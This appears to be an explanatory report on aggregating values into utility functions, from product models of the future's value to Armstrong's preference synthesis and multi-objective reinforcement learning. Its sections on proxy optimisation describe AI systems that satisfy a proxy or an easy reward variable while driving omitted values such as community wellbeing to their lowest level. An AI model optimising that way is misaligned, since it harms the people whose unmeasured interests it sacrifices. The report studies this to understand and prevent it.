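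Moorhouse and MacAskill measure value using the von Neumann–Morgenstern method, assigning 0 to extinction and 1 to a "best feasible future", which is at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. They call a future "mostly great" if it is worth more than 0.5 and a "eutopia" if it is worth more than 0.9.

*No Easy Eutopia* uses a toy model in which the value of the future is the product of N factors, each drawn independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1. It gives the example of factors of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, which have an average of 0.78 and a product of 0.021. With five factors, the expected product is about 0.03, and a quarter of futures have a value above 0.034.

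Two analogies support treating the value of the future as a product. The first is that individual wealth has a roughly lognormal distribution, as it would if many independent factors multiplied to produce it. But this analogy concerns the causes of wealth, and causes can multiply even if the values of different goods add up. The second is that someone whose life goes well in every way except for chronic pain or severe depression may have a level of wellbeing closer to the median than to the best lives. This suggests something milder than a simple product, because a product with one factor near zero is itself near zero, while a median life is usually well worth living.

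### Ten factors, independent or correlated

Suppose there are ten factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Their average has a mean of 0.5 whether or not they are independent. If they are independent, the mean of their product is the product of their means, (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024, or about 0.001. The median product is much lower, at about 0.00006, because a few futures with unusually large products pull up the mean. The negative logarithm of each factor has an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the sum of ten of these has a median of about 9.67, so the median product is about e^−9.67.

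If the factors are perfectly correlated, they all equal a single number u and the product is u¹⁰. Its mean is 1/11, which is 93 times the mean for independent factors, and its median is 1/1,024. The table uses the essay's definitions of "best feasible" and "mostly great".

| Factors | Relation | Mean | Median | Best feasible | Share of futures mostly great |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Independent | 0.031 | 0.009 | 0.64 | 0.6% |
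| 5 | Move together | 0.167 | 0.031 | 1.00 | 13% |
| 10 | Independent | 0.001 | 0.00006 | 0.11 | 0.08% |
| 10 | Move together | 0.091 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 7% |

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that great futures are a narrow target if they make up less than about 1% of the possibilities. The share is below that threshold when the factors are independent and well above it when they move together, even though each factor has the same distribution in both cases. The pessimistic conclusion therefore depends on the factors being independent as well as on multiplying them.

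MacAskill makes this point with five factors in *How to Make the Future Better*, a later essay in the series. He infers that one decision-maker who settled every major question could be better in expectation than many decision-makers, even if that person did somewhat worse on each question. But the rest of his essay favours spreading power, and he warns that centralised power has a terrible record.

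Some positive correlation between the factors seems likely, since a society that reasons carefully about digital minds will probably reason carefully about population size too. But factors can also compete for the same resources, which makes their expected product lower than if they were independent. For example, if one factor is u, distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, and another is 1 − u, their product has a mean of 1/6, compared with 1/4 for two independent uniform factors.

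The uniform distribution is a further assumption, representing futures in which people try no harder than they do today to bring about the best outcomes. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, the next essay in the series, warns against concluding that great futures are very unlikely. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, but aircraft are common because people set out to build them. If deliberate effort kept each of the ten factors between 0.9 and 1, the mean product would be about 0.6 even if the factors were independent.

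The product must also measure value, not just rank futures. The tenth root of the product ranks them in the same order, but its mean for ten independent factors is about 0.39. If every factor is at 0.5, the future is only as good on the product as a 1 in 1,024 chance of perfection, with extinction otherwise, while on the tenth root it is as good as an even chance. Intuitions about such gambles tend to favour the tenth root. Moorhouse and MacAskill would intuitively choose common-sense utopia over a 10% chance of a best-case future and a 90% chance of extinction, but they conclude that this intuition is mistaken.

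### Whether a fragile future is worth improving

Carl Shulman objected that if value is the product of numerous fragile factors, any intervention will still leave many of them wrong. A tenfold improvement might raise the value from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁹ of the optimum. But in a world that tends to get things right, preventing a disruption such as a permanent dictatorship could save almost all of the optimal value.

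The toy model supports his view when there are many factors. Perfecting one independent factor doubles the expected value regardless of the number of factors, but the absolute gain falls from 0.03 with five factors to 0.001 with ten and about 10⁻³⁰ with a hundred.

MacAskill replied to the objection in the discussion of *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the essay. He agreed that it holds with a hundred factors but thought it might fail with five. People could also concentrate on worlds where only one factor is still wrong, or improve all the factors together. But the model doesn't specify the number of factors. The summary lists thirteen kinds of mistake, and with thirteen independent factors the gain from perfecting one is about 0.0001.

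He also distinguished two reasons why a great future might be easy to reach. One is that future people might discover the right values and pursue them, in which case he accepted Shulman's argument. The other is that the correct ethical theory might be undemanding. Comparing the stakes then requires a common scale for different ethical theories, and he considered it a big mistake to assume that the gap between 0 and 100% of the optimum matters equally on all of them. This is the same normalisation problem that arises when combining properties, applied to ethical theories.

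### The fragility of value

Yudkowsky (2009) gave an earlier version of the idea in *Value is Fragile*, claiming that a future would contain "almost nothing of worth" unless its guiding goals inherited human morals in reliable detail. For example, if the beings who control the future shared every human value except the dislike of repetition, they might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. According to his *In Praise of Boredom*, losing any one of boredom, sympathy or consciousness would eliminate most of the future's expected value.

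The need to learn gives an agent a reason to explore only while it has something useful to learn. Once it has solved its practical problems, it could still settle on a single experience. This answers the common objection that any capable agent needs something like boredom, because an agent that keeps repeating itself learns nothing.

The boredom example is evidence against a plain sum, because losing one of ten equally weighted properties would lower the sum by at most a tenth of its maximum. But the example fits a minimum just as well as a product, since both are zero when any factor is zero. They differ when factors are only moderately low. If all ten factors are 0.5, the minimum is 0.5 and the product is about 0.001. For ten independent factors distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, the mean of the minimum is 1/11, which is also the mean of the product when the factors are perfectly correlated.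 The boredom example alone is therefore not a reason to think that futures that are mediocre in every respect have almost no value.

Yudkowsky also expects the loss for a different reason. He thinks a powerful optimiser will tend to drive any property its goals omit towards zero, because spending resources on that property leaves fewer for the goals. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's model, nobody pushes any factor down, and bad luck on one factor is enough to cause the loss.

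### Whether the values of the factors add up

Philosophers have long disputed whether the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its parts. *The Significance of Value Additivity* cites G. E. Moore, who warned in 1903 of "organic unities", wholes whose value differs from that sum. For example, a football team of mediocre players who coordinate well may beat a team of brilliant individualists, and a knife and fork are much more useful together than apart. These examples concern success or usefulness, but one of Moore's own examples concerns things that are good in themselves. A beautiful object that nobody sees has little value, and so does bare awareness, but awareness of beauty is very valuable.

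On Moore's view, the parts keep whatever value they have, and the whole adds or subtracts some more. This is closer to a sum with an interaction term than to a bare product, in which a part is worth nothing when another is missing.

In *The additive fallacy*, Kagan (1988) criticised what he called contrast arguments. In such an argument, a philosopher compares two cases that differ in one factor, finds no moral difference and concludes that the factor never matters in itself. For example, in a pair of cases by James Rachels, one man drowns his young cousin for an inheritance. Another man plans to do the same, but sees his cousin slip in the bath and watches the child drown. The two men seem equally bad, so killing is supposedly no worse than letting die.

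Comparing one pair of futures can show that a factor is unimportant if the factors are added together, but not if they are multiplied, because then changing one factor makes no difference while another is 0. For example, two miserable futures might seem equally bad although only one of them is diverse, but diversity could still matter a great deal among happy people. Similarly, even if repetition ruins one imagined future, as in the fragility argument, it might not ruin every other.

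Wolfgang Schwarz's *Is value additive?* defends the unpopular view that a thing's total goodness is always the sum of the goodness of its features. It assumes that there are ultimate bearers of value, such as things that a person desires for their own sake. This suggests a reply to Moore that if awareness of beauty is what matters, then it is a single ultimate bearer of value, and neither unseen beauty nor awareness alone is one.

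This kind of redescription works well for total utilitarianism, the theory that the value of a population is the sum of everyone's wellbeing. Moorhouse and MacAskill cite the theory as an example of a product, because total wellbeing is the number of beings times their average wellbeing. But the same total is a sum if the things being combined are individual lives. Redescribing it doesn't make the future less fragile, since a universe full of the wrong kind of beings is still worth almost nothing if every term in the sum is close to zero.

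Other factors are harder to redescribe. If happiness, autonomy and diversity multiply, a defender of sums could list "happiness with autonomy and diversity" as one item. With one such item for each complete combination of properties, any utility function can be written as a sum. Ten yes-or-no properties then need 1,024 numbers again, and additivity no longer rules out any utility function. To make a substantive claim, the defender needs an independent way to decide what belongs on the list. Diversity is a difficult case because it is a relation between lives, not a property of any single life.

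### Zero points and signs

Even someone who rejects sums has reasons to avoid a bare product, which is an extreme case of Keeney's multiplicative form. In a bare product, no property has any value while the others are at their worst.

A product depends on where each factor's zero lies. Extinction is worth 0 on the essay's scale, so a factor should be zero only if that makes the future no better than extinction, however good everything else is. Many flaws are less serious. Someone who thinks that a happy and free civilisation of identical clones loses 40% of its value through lack of diversity should use a diversity factor that runs from 0.6 to 1. If all ten factors were independent and uniform over that range, the mean of their product would be about 0.11 instead of 0.001. Moving a zero can also change which of two futures ranks higher, as it did with the town's safety scale.

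The toy model also leaves out futures worse than extinction, although Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss them elsewhere in the essay. Allowing negative factors would produce absurd results. A future that scored −0.5 for wellbeing and −0.4 for the treatment of digital minds would be worth +0.2, more than one that scored +0.5 and +0.3.

One solution is to let only a single factor, such as average wellbeing, fall below zero. The other factors then magnify the future's value, whether good or bad. This is plausible for population size but much less so for autonomy, because it would imply that giving miserable people more control over their lives makes the future worse.

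Finally, the product is zero if any factor is zero, so a future with one zero and nine perfect scores has the same value as a future with ten zeros. Someone who maximises the product has no reason to improve any other factor while the zero remains. Keeney's full formula can avoid this problem by giving each factor some value of its own, but doing so abandons the model's main claim, that one flaw destroys all the value.

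### Linear and bounded views

Moorhouse and MacAskill's second argument that great futures are a narrow target does not require the value of the whole future to be a product. It begins with linear views, on which the greatest achievable value grows in proportion to the resources available. Humanity could eventually affect about 20 billion galaxies, so on these views an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value.

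Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the best uses of resources to produce far more value per unit than almost any others, especially if that value is a product of performance on many dimensions. Linear views, which add up value across regions of space and time, therefore don't guarantee optimism either, even if the future is large.

On a bounded view, the value of the future cannot exceed some fixed bound. If the bound applies to the whole universe, which may contain vast numbers of other civilisations, humanity can change the total only slightly. A smooth curve is nearly straight over a small interval, so the view is approximately linear in practice. The bound matters only if it applies to humanity's own contribution and is low enough for humanity to approach it.

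The result then depends on how the view combines good and bad things. Let v(x) = 1 − 2^(−x) be the value of x star systems of good things, so one star system has half the upper bound of 1. Let bad things count equally in the other direction. Suppose humanity settles 10²² star systems and one of them is bad.

- If the view values goods and bads separately and then adds the results, the goods are worth almost 1 and the bads −0.5. The total is 0.5, and any further bads would prevent the future from being mostly great.
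- If the view subtracts the bads from the goods first and then applies v, the total is almost 1.

Moorhouse and MacAskill consider the separate method more natural, but it requires a great future to contain practically no bads. The joint method makes great futures easy to reach, but it has a strange consequence. If a million galaxies of bads exactly cancel some amount of goods, the future is worth 0, and adding a common-sense utopia around one more star makes it mostly great. If the bads have no lower bound, a small chance of a terrible future can outweigh a large chance of a near-best one, so the view may favour extinction. They conclude that few plausible views make great futures easy to reach.

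One commenter on the summary found the separate method implausible because it is unclear whether to count moments, lives or galaxies. They proposed multiplying average welfare by a concave function of the number of individuals, or by a linear function when welfare is negative. Under this proposal, one more happy galaxy barely changes the value of a future that already contains countless others.

MacAskill recognised this as a version of a view first proposed by Yew-Kwang Ng, and agreed that it avoids the strange consequence. But the view must still apply only to humanity's contribution, and it makes the value of each region depend on what exists elsewhere. It would also probably give near-term extinction a high expected value. The commenter accepted that these were important weaknesses and, on balance, preferred to add up total welfare.

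## One person's preferences added together, and the effect of diminishing returns

Keeney and Nair began with a list of goals that a committee had already written down and measured. Most people have no such list for everything they care about. In 2019 Stuart Armstrong, who works on AI safety, proposed a way to build one person's utility function from the many small preferences already in that person's mind. His method puts them on a common scale, weights them and adds most of them up. Armstrong wants a function that a powerful AI system could safely maximise, so a flaw in how it combines preferences could do far more damage than a flaw in a company's scoring scheme.

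### From partial preferences to a utility function

A partial preference, in Armstrong's sense, is a comparison inside someone's mental model between two situations that differ in only one respect. Examples are wishing to be rich and not wanting to walk down an alley for fear of a mugging. Armstrong looks for preferences in mental models because behaviour alone cannot reveal them. Someone who pursues a goal well acts exactly like someone who has the opposite goal and pursues it as badly as possible.

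People have only a few of these models in mind at any moment. Armstrong therefore includes the ones that short hypothetical questions would bring up, and excludes long questions because they could create preferences that the person did not have before. The synthesis then has four main steps:

1. Group similar partial preferences and generalise each group so that it compares all possible histories. A fear of mugging might become a dislike of violence and theft anywhere, though it would still be silent about everything else.
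2. Normalise the resulting component utilities.
3. Give each one a weight that reflects how strongly the person holds it, with less weight for preferences about extreme situations.
4. Add them up.

People also have preferences about their preferences, such as wanting to be more generous, and these raise or lower the weights. The function covers histories as well as present states, because people hold views such as "don't speak ill of the dead".

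In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, Armstrong said he wants a utility function because it would be stable. He thinks people and machines without one lose value pointlessly, and that this pushes them towards having one anyway. He does not want the function to be elegant, because he considers the risk of losing valuable preferences much greater than any gain from making them simpler and more consistent.

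Many of a person's preferences will conflict. Armstrong proposes weighting and adding them, and says that "any compromise will then appear naturally from the weighted sum". His example is an altruist with murderous urges, who could combine charity work with aggressive online games. Whether a sum produces compromises depends on the normalisation, the component utilities and the options available.

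### Smiles and normalisation

One of Armstrong's toy models has 100 people, of whom n are smiling. Someone believes that more smiles always make the world better, but also finds it creepy when almost everyone smiles. The component utility for the belief is u₁ = 2n − 100. The component utility for the creepiness, u₂, is 0 up to 94 smiles and falls by 2 with each further smile.

Adding the raw utilities with equal weights makes all worlds with 94 or more smiles tie, because each smile beyond 94 adds 2 to u₁ and subtracts 2 from u₂. Armstrong instead divides each component utility by the difference between its maximum and its average over all 101 worlds. This difference is 100 for u₁ but only 42/101, or about 0.42, for u₂, because u₂ is at its maximum in 95 of the worlds. Each smile beyond 94 then adds 0.02 to the scaled u₁ and subtracts about 4.8 from the scaled u₂, so the world with 94 smiles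 is best unless the weight on u₂ is below about 1/240 of the weight on u₁.

This normalisation favours preferences that rule out a few histories and are indifferent between the rest. Armstrong thinks this is acceptable, because someone who rules out one world in 101 still leaves 100 for other preferences to choose from. But the average depends on which histories are on the list. If the list included only the eleven worlds with at least 90 smiles, the normalisation would make u₂ count 2.6 times as much relative to u₁, instead of 240 times. An analyst who normalises preferences over all possible histories therefore has to decide which histories to count and how finely to divide them.

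Armstrong also reverses both beliefs. Suppose someone dislikes smiles but finds it wonderful when nearly everyone smiles. With equal weights, the best world has no smiles. If the weight on near-universal smiling rises above about 1.93 times the weight on disliking smiles, the best world jumps to 100 smiles. No choice of weights produces a compromise between 0 and 100. Normalisation only changes where the jump occurs. For example, dividing each component utility by its full range would make 0 and 100 smiles tie at equal weights.

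### Preferences about oneself

Armstrong suggests a different rule, a soft minimum, for combining preferences about what kind of person to be. For instance, he wants to understand black holes himself, which is separate from wanting somebody to understand them. Such preferences seem more fragile to him than preferences about the world, and with a soft minimum a gain in one cannot easily make up for a loss in another.

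A common formula for a soft minimum is −log(e^(−u₁) + e^(−u₂)), which also works with negative scores. Suppose someone wants to be honest and brave, and a history scores 3 for honesty and 1 for bravery. A small gain in bravery is then worth about 7.4 (e²) times as much as an equal gain in honesty. In a sum with equal weights, the two gains would be worth the same.

Like the minimum, a soft minimum depends on each preference's zero point as well as its scale. Adding 3 to every bravery score, which raises the score in this history from 1 to 4, changes no decision in a sum, but in the soft minimum it makes the gain in honesty worth about 2.7 times the gain in bravery. Armstrong takes the zero points from the person's view of the status quo. To make an identity preference less important, he would shift its zero point rather than change its weight.

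Armstrong later wrote that he really needs to distinguish preferences that people want to add from preferences that they want to combine with a soft minimum, whatever the preferences are about. He also thinks that people's preferences in general are closer to a soft minimum than to a plain sum. When a reader doubted that this described their own preferences, he replied that most people would find it quite bad if lives became much shorter, a totalitarian government took over or everyone became poor, even if the other two areas improved to compensate.

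His other evidence is that people do not feel that a world with 10³⁶ inhabitants is a trillion times better than one with 10²⁴, even if they claim that total wellbeing is what matters. That could equally be evidence for a sum with diminishing returns. In a sum of square roots, enough extra wealth can make up for any takeover. This is not always possible with the soft minimum above, because it can never exceed the lowest score.

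### How far a partial preference reaches

Armstrong had written that standard machine learning should already be able to do the first step of the synthesis, generalising preferences to all histories. A reader who values positive conscious experiences objected that extending this preference to all histories would require something like Demski's missing "consciousness-detector". Armstrong replied that the difficulty belongs to an earlier stage, where the method works out what a person's concepts refer to, and agreed that machine learning cannot yet do that at all.

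This reply shifts the problem but does not reduce it. Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that human values are changeable, manipulable, contradictory and underdefined, and that only the last is really hard to deal with. For example, if an elected leader starts acting in an authoritarian way, the situation may resemble both a tyranny to resist and an ordinary democratic setback to endure. People who have never considered such a case have no preference about it yet.

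He proposes two partial remedies. One is to split a concept that stops making sense in unfamiliar conditions into ideas that apply more widely. For example, people who want "natural" products often assume that these are healthy, traditional and non-polluting. The other is to avoid histories in which moral categories stop making sense, because he thinks such histories are more likely to be very bad than very good. The synthesis can therefore attach a small penalty to ambiguous extreme situations.

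Another reader asked what the inputs of the function are, and whether they include the internal state of the AI system. Armstrong defines the function over states of the world and of the person, including their past, but sets aside the question of how to model the world. The reader doubted that this question could be set aside. An AI system can improve its model of the world as it learns, but a utility function fixed at the start has to refer to things in some particular model. Another comment gave the example of a robot that should accept correction. Accepting correction is a property of how the robot makes decisions, so its designers would have to translate it into a property of histories, and each translation could introduce errors.

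There was also an objection to seeking compromises at all. If one moral theory is true, a synthesis that gives it only a small share of the universe's resources could be a terrible outcome. Armstrong said he would defer to such a theory if someone had compelling reasons for it, but that he thought this very unlikely.

### A robot with two squares

The simplest test of Armstrong's claim about compromise is his own example of a robot on a row of three squares. It starts in the middle and can move one square or stay put on each turn. The robot assigns a probability of 50.1% to a reward function that gives 1 for each turn on the left square, and 49.9% to one that gives 1 for each turn on the right square. It will never find out which is correct. The expected reward per turn is 0.501 on the left and 0.499 on the right, so the robot goes left and stays there for ever.

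It seems wrong for such a small difference to decide everything. Many people would see this as an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Armstrong disagrees. He argues that someone who cares only about the right square, but doesn't yet know which reward will turn out to be more probable, should accept the rule "maximise the more probable one". The rule offers an even chance of getting every turn on that square, whereas moving back and forth wastes turns in the middle.

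He thinks the result seems wrong because our preferences are not linear. A universe with twice as much friendship and no fun is worse than one with both. A sum of linear rewards cannot express this, but a sum of component utilities with diminishing returns can.

To see how much difference this makes, suppose that the robot has 100 turns to divide between the squares and that moving takes no time. With linear rewards it still spends all 100 on the left. If a turns on a square are worth √a, it maximises 0.501√a + 0.499√(100 − a). At the best division, an extra turn must be worth the same on either square:

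0.501/√a = 0.499/√(100 − a)

Turns on the left and right are therefore in the ratio (0.501/0.499)², which gives about 50.2 on the left and 49.8 on the right. The expected utility is 7.07, compared with 5.01 for staying on the left throughout.

The table gives the best number of turns on the left for other beliefs and other rates of diminishing returns. Each heading gives the probability of the left reward.

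| Value of a turns on a square | 50.1% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| a^0.9 | 51.0 | 98.3 | 100.0 |
| √a | 50.2 | 69.2 | 98.8 |
| log a | 50.1 | 60 | 90 |

When the beliefs are almost equal, even an exponent of 0.9 produces an almost equal split. When one reward is much more probable, the split depends heavily on how quickly returns diminish. If the right-hand square has a 10% chance of being correct, it gets only 1.2 turns with square roots but 10 with logarithms.

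In Armstrong's own version, the reward for another turn on a square after n turns there is 1/(log n + 1). Later rewards also count slightly less than earlier ones, because otherwise no policy would be best. He concludes that the robot will visit both squares infinitely often, as long as neither reward has a probability of zero. The reward on the occupied square keeps falling towards zero, so it eventually becomes worthwhile to visit the other square.

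The robot can take a very long time to try the less likely square. Ignoring travel and the discount, a robot that is 90% confident in the left reward first goes right after about e⁸ (3,000) turns. If it is 99% confident, it first goes right after about e⁹⁸ (4 × 10⁴²) turns. Even if the robot keeps visiting both squares for ever, it may not split its time reasonably. With probabilities of 60% for left and 40% for right, it has spent about 52,000 turns on the left by the time it has spent 1,000 on the right, and the right square's share then keeps shrinking towards zero.

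### The shape of the trade-off frontier

A graph shows when maximising a weighted sum leads to a compromise. Each possible plan is a point, with its value on the left reward along one axis and its value on the right reward along the other. The trade-off frontier is the set of plans for which getting more of one reward would mean getting less of the other. If a straight line whose slope depends on the weights is moved outwards across the possible plans, the last point it touches is the plan with the highest weighted sum.

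With linear rewards and 100 turns, the frontier is a straight line, so the best plan is at one end unless the slopes match exactly. With square roots, the two values are √a and √(100 − a). Their squares add to 100, so the frontier is a quarter of a circle, and a small change in the weights moves the best plan only slightly. If the frontier bends inwards, as it does for the person who dislikes smiles unless nearly everyone is smiling, the best plan is always at one end.

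Diminishing returns bend the frontier outwards, and useful extra options can too. Armstrong adds two squares to the linear version of his example. One gives 0.7 on the left reward and 0.5 on the right, and the other gives the reverse. The robot now settles on the square with 0.7 and 0.5, where its expected reward is 0.6 per turn. It would make the same choice if the left reward's probability were anywhere between 50% and 62.5%. Above 62.5%, it would return to the original left square.

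If the extra squares instead give 1.5 on one reward and −0.1 on the other, the robot chooses the square that harms the right reward. Armstrong first called the two cases positive-sum and negative-sum interactions. A reader noted that the total is higher in the harmful case, at 1.4 compared with 1.2, and suggested that what matters is the lower of the two rewards. Armstrong agreed that he had used the wrong term.

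He expects compromises to be easier in a very large future. With the energy of billions of galaxies available, even a minor preference is likely to offer the best return on resources at some point. Diminishing returns help, but he thinks this is likely even without them. Having more resources does not help with preferences that directly oppose each other, such as wanting more pain and wanting less, though he thinks few are exact opposites.

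### Guessing the rate of diminishing returns

A reader who summarised the robot example liked it but doubted that anyone could infer how quickly returns diminish. A wrong rate could lead to a milder version of the original problem. Averaging over several candidate rates may not help, because the slow rates would probably dominate the average.

Suppose the robot has a million turns and considers the two squares equally important. If it is certain that a turns on either square are worth √a, it gives each square half a million turns. Now suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that the left square has no diminishing returns, so that a turns there would be worth a. The right square then gets only about 25 of the million turns, because any further turn there would add less expected utility than a 10% chance of a full point on the left.

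The outcome depends on the common scale. In the calculation, the linear and square-root candidates are equal at one turn, so the linear one is worth a thousand times as much at a million turns. If the designer instead sets them equal at a million turns, the robot divides its time about 52% to 48%. Normalising over the attainable range removes most of the effect in this case, but the designer has to know how much of each property is attainable. If the designer fixes the scale using ordinary amounts of friendship or wealth, and then applies the function to a history that spans galaxies, a property with diminishing returns will be neglected, as the right square is by the robot.

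Another reason Armstrong recommends normalisation is that, among many candidate reward functions, some will be much easier to satisfy than others, and a system that maximises their expected value will concentrate on those. For example, increasing a variable labelled "flourishing lives" might be easier than helping people flourish. He considers it a more serious problem if the correct function is very improbable or missing from the list, in which case no method of averaging the candidates will recover it.

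### Properties that the function omits

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyse what happens when a utility function leaves out some of the properties that matter. In their model, a state of the world has a level of each of L properties, and a person's true utility rises with each. Raising any property uses more of a shared, limited supply of resources. Each property has a lowest possible level. The person gives a robot a proxy utility function that depends on only some of the properties.

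Their first result is that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted property is at its lowest possible level there. This proves a version of what Yudkowsky expected of powerful optimisers. If an omitted property were above its lowest level, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise a property that the proxy includes. That would increase the proxy, so the optimisation would not have settled. The proof does not depend on whether the true utility is a sum, a product or a minimum.

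Whether the final state is bad does depend on the form of the true utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if every set of affordable states above a given utility is closed and bounded, optimising any such proxy eventually pushes true utility below any level one cares to name, provided that some omitted property can fall far enough. This condition holds if three others do:

- Utility and cost are both sums of separate terms, one for each property.
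- The utility gained per unit of resources spent on a property never rises as the property increases, and tends to zero.
- The cost of an extra unit of a property never falls below some positive amount.

The second of these describes diminishing returns, relative to cost. Diminishing returns protect a property that the function includes, because its last few units are the most valuable and the robot keeps them. They make the loss worse if the function omits the property, because the robot takes those valuable units to add to properties that are already plentiful.

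Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a content-recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community wellbeing. The true utility is the sum of the levels of these four attributes, and the squares of the levels can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement.

Suppose the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 each and diversity and wellbeing at 7 each, for a total of 16. If it raises revenue and engagement evenly and lowers diversity and wellbeing to compensate, the total rises to 20 when all four levels are 5, then falls to about 14.1 as diversity and wellbeing reach zero. In the simulations, true utility eventually fell for every pair of properties that the proxy could include.

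They also consider two ways to avoid this. If the robot must keep all omitted properties constant, a suitably chosen proxy can only lead to improvements. Alternatively, the person can regularly update the proxy to include the properties on which extra resources currently do the most good. If both measures are used and some further assumptions hold, the process converges to the best state.

In the reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) published by NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, one reviewer objected that a robot required to keep everything else constant would have to keep cutting a growing tree back to its original height. The reviewer also noted that anyone who knew which properties mattered most would already need to know the true utility function, and could simply give that to the robot. Another reviewer called separability into a sum an incredibly strong assumption,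 and thought that the requirement that utility rise with every property was "doing a lot of work".

### Missing properties and forms that are too simple

Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, accepts the result about omitted properties but finds the condition for disaster both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the lower limits on the properties may prevent much harm. Suppose true utility is happiness plus beauty, x + y, the resource constraint is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and neither property can fall below zero. Maximising happiness alone leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, so utility is about 4.25. That is worse than a starting point of (3, 3), where utility is 6, but slightly better than (2, 2), where it is 4. The condition is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower bound, and optimising a proxy can do harm under those functions too.

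Neth proposes a simpler condition, which he calls Actual Balance. It holds if some property that the proxy omits is currently above its lowest level, and every feasible state with that property at its lowest level is worse than the present one. When it holds, fully optimising the proxy makes things worse than doing nothing. The condition depends only on how true utility ranks states, so it applies to any of the forms in this report.

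Some of these forms meet it much more easily than others. The table applies three forms to Neth's example, with happiness as the proxy.

| True utility | At (3, 3) | At (2, 2) | After maximising happiness | Best affordable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x + y | 6 | 4 | 4.25 | 6.64 |
| x × y | 9 | 4 | 0 | 11.04 |
| min(x, y) | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3.32 |

If utility is the product or the minimum of happiness and beauty, any state with some of both is better than the result of maximising happiness alone. Someone whose values combine in either of these ways therefore has more reason to worry about leaving a value out than someone whose values are added together.

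Neth distinguishes proxies that omit properties from proxies that include every property but combine them too simply, for example with an unweighted sum instead of a weighted one. The theorem about omitted properties applies only to the first kind. In his example, using the wrong weights does little harm. If true utility is x + 2y, maximising the proxy x + y gives a true utility of 9.97, compared with a possible 10.21. Maximising a proxy that leaves out beauty gives 4.25.

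When the frontier is straight, a utility function whose form is too simple can still do as much damage as one that omits a property. If the true value of each square is the square root of the turns spent there, the robot with linear rewards is maximising an overly simple proxy. Its function gives the right-hand square nearly half the weight, but the robot spends no turns there and loses 29% of the attainable utility. It is therefore not enough to check that the function includes every important property.

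Since proxies are often unavoidable, Neth suggests optimising one only until true utility starts to fall, then looking for a better one. Someone has to notice the fall, which may be difficult if the damage is delayed or affects something nobody can measure. He also points out that the results concern the long run and do not predict when the decline will begin.

### Values without a common scale

Armstrong's synthesis assumes that weights can make a person's values comparable. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, deny that this is always possible. They imagine someone who must choose between staying in a democracy, where they are at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may prefer neither option and yet not consider them equally good. They call this a preferential gap,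 and cite experiments that found such gaps in people's preferences.

A gap differs from a tie because a small improvement to one option does not settle it. If the two countries were equal, an extra £100 a year in one of them should decide the matter, but when there is a gap it might well make no difference. No utility function can represent this, however it combines properties, because for any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. Gaps also violate completeness, the first of the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions.

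One alternative is to let the utility of an option be an interval, or a list of separate scores, instead of a single number. Suppose an inhabitant of the town is comparing histories A (1.0 for friendship, 0.1 for safety), B (0.5 for both) and C (0.6 and 0.3), and is only willing to say that friendship deserves between 40% and 60% of the total weight. A and B both score higher than C for every weight in that range. But B scores higher than A when friendship has 40% of the weight, and A scores higher than B when it has 60%. The inhabitant can therefore reject C but can't rank A against B, and raising A's friendship score by 0.01 would not change that.

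Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling human decisions in three stages. People evaluate the options on each value separately, compare the values as far as they can in the circumstances, and then decide, though some comparisons may still be open. In the second stage, people may combine the values in a weighted sum, but they may also put one value strictly before another, or set a minimum level for some values and maximise the rest. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider utility functions useful approximations within narrow tasks where people are willing to trade their values off.

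Armstrong's main reply to such proposals is that preferences without a utility function tend to lose value and drift. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that agents can be rational and avoid exploitation without maximising expected utility. If they are right, the inhabitant can leave the choice between A and B open without being irrational. Armstrong's method would still assign a weight and rank one above the other.

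## Agents that protect their worst-served objective

Armstrong proposed a soft minimum for preferences about what kind of person to be. Reinforcement learning researchers have built simple agents that combine their goals in a similar way. Each property that such an agent should promote is called an objective and has its own reward. A delivery robot, for example, might have one reward for speed and another for not knocking things over. Its designers have to combine these rewards without letting the robot sacrifice one objective for the other.

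### Balanced outcomes that no weighted sum selects

Suppose an agent can reach three outcomes, with scores of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on two objectives. With weights w and 1 − w, the weighted sums are w, 1 − w and 0.4. At least one of w and 1 − w is 0.5 or more, so an agent that maximizes the weighted sum never chooses the balanced outcome, whatever the weights. An agent that maximizes the minimum score chooses it, because the minimums are 0, 0 and 0.4.

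On a graph of the trade-off frontier, the balanced outcome lies behind the straight line that joins the other two. An outcome of (0.6, 0.6) would lie in front of the line, and any w between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it. *gTLO* (2022) describes how learning agents that use weighted sums cannot find policies (rules for choosing actions) in regions behind such a line. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *FairDICE*, also reject weighted sums for goals such as maximising the minimum. Their method learns non-additive forms from a fixed set of recorded behaviour, without a search for suitable weights.

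Other functions also select the balanced outcome. Averaging the square roots gives the three outcomes scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.63, and a power mean with equal weights selects the balanced outcome for any positive exponent below about 0.76. The example is therefore an argument against trading objectives at a constant rate, but not for the minimum in particular.

### What the minimum costs

Because only the lowest score counts, (0.4, 0.4) and (0.4, 1) tie, and (0.41, 0.41) beats both.

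Using the minimum as the score also makes learning harder. An agent learns by trying actions and checking whether its score rises. If safety is its worst objective and it discovers a better way to promote friendship, the minimum stays the same. The agent gets no signal that the discovery was useful, although it may need that discovery once safety has improved.
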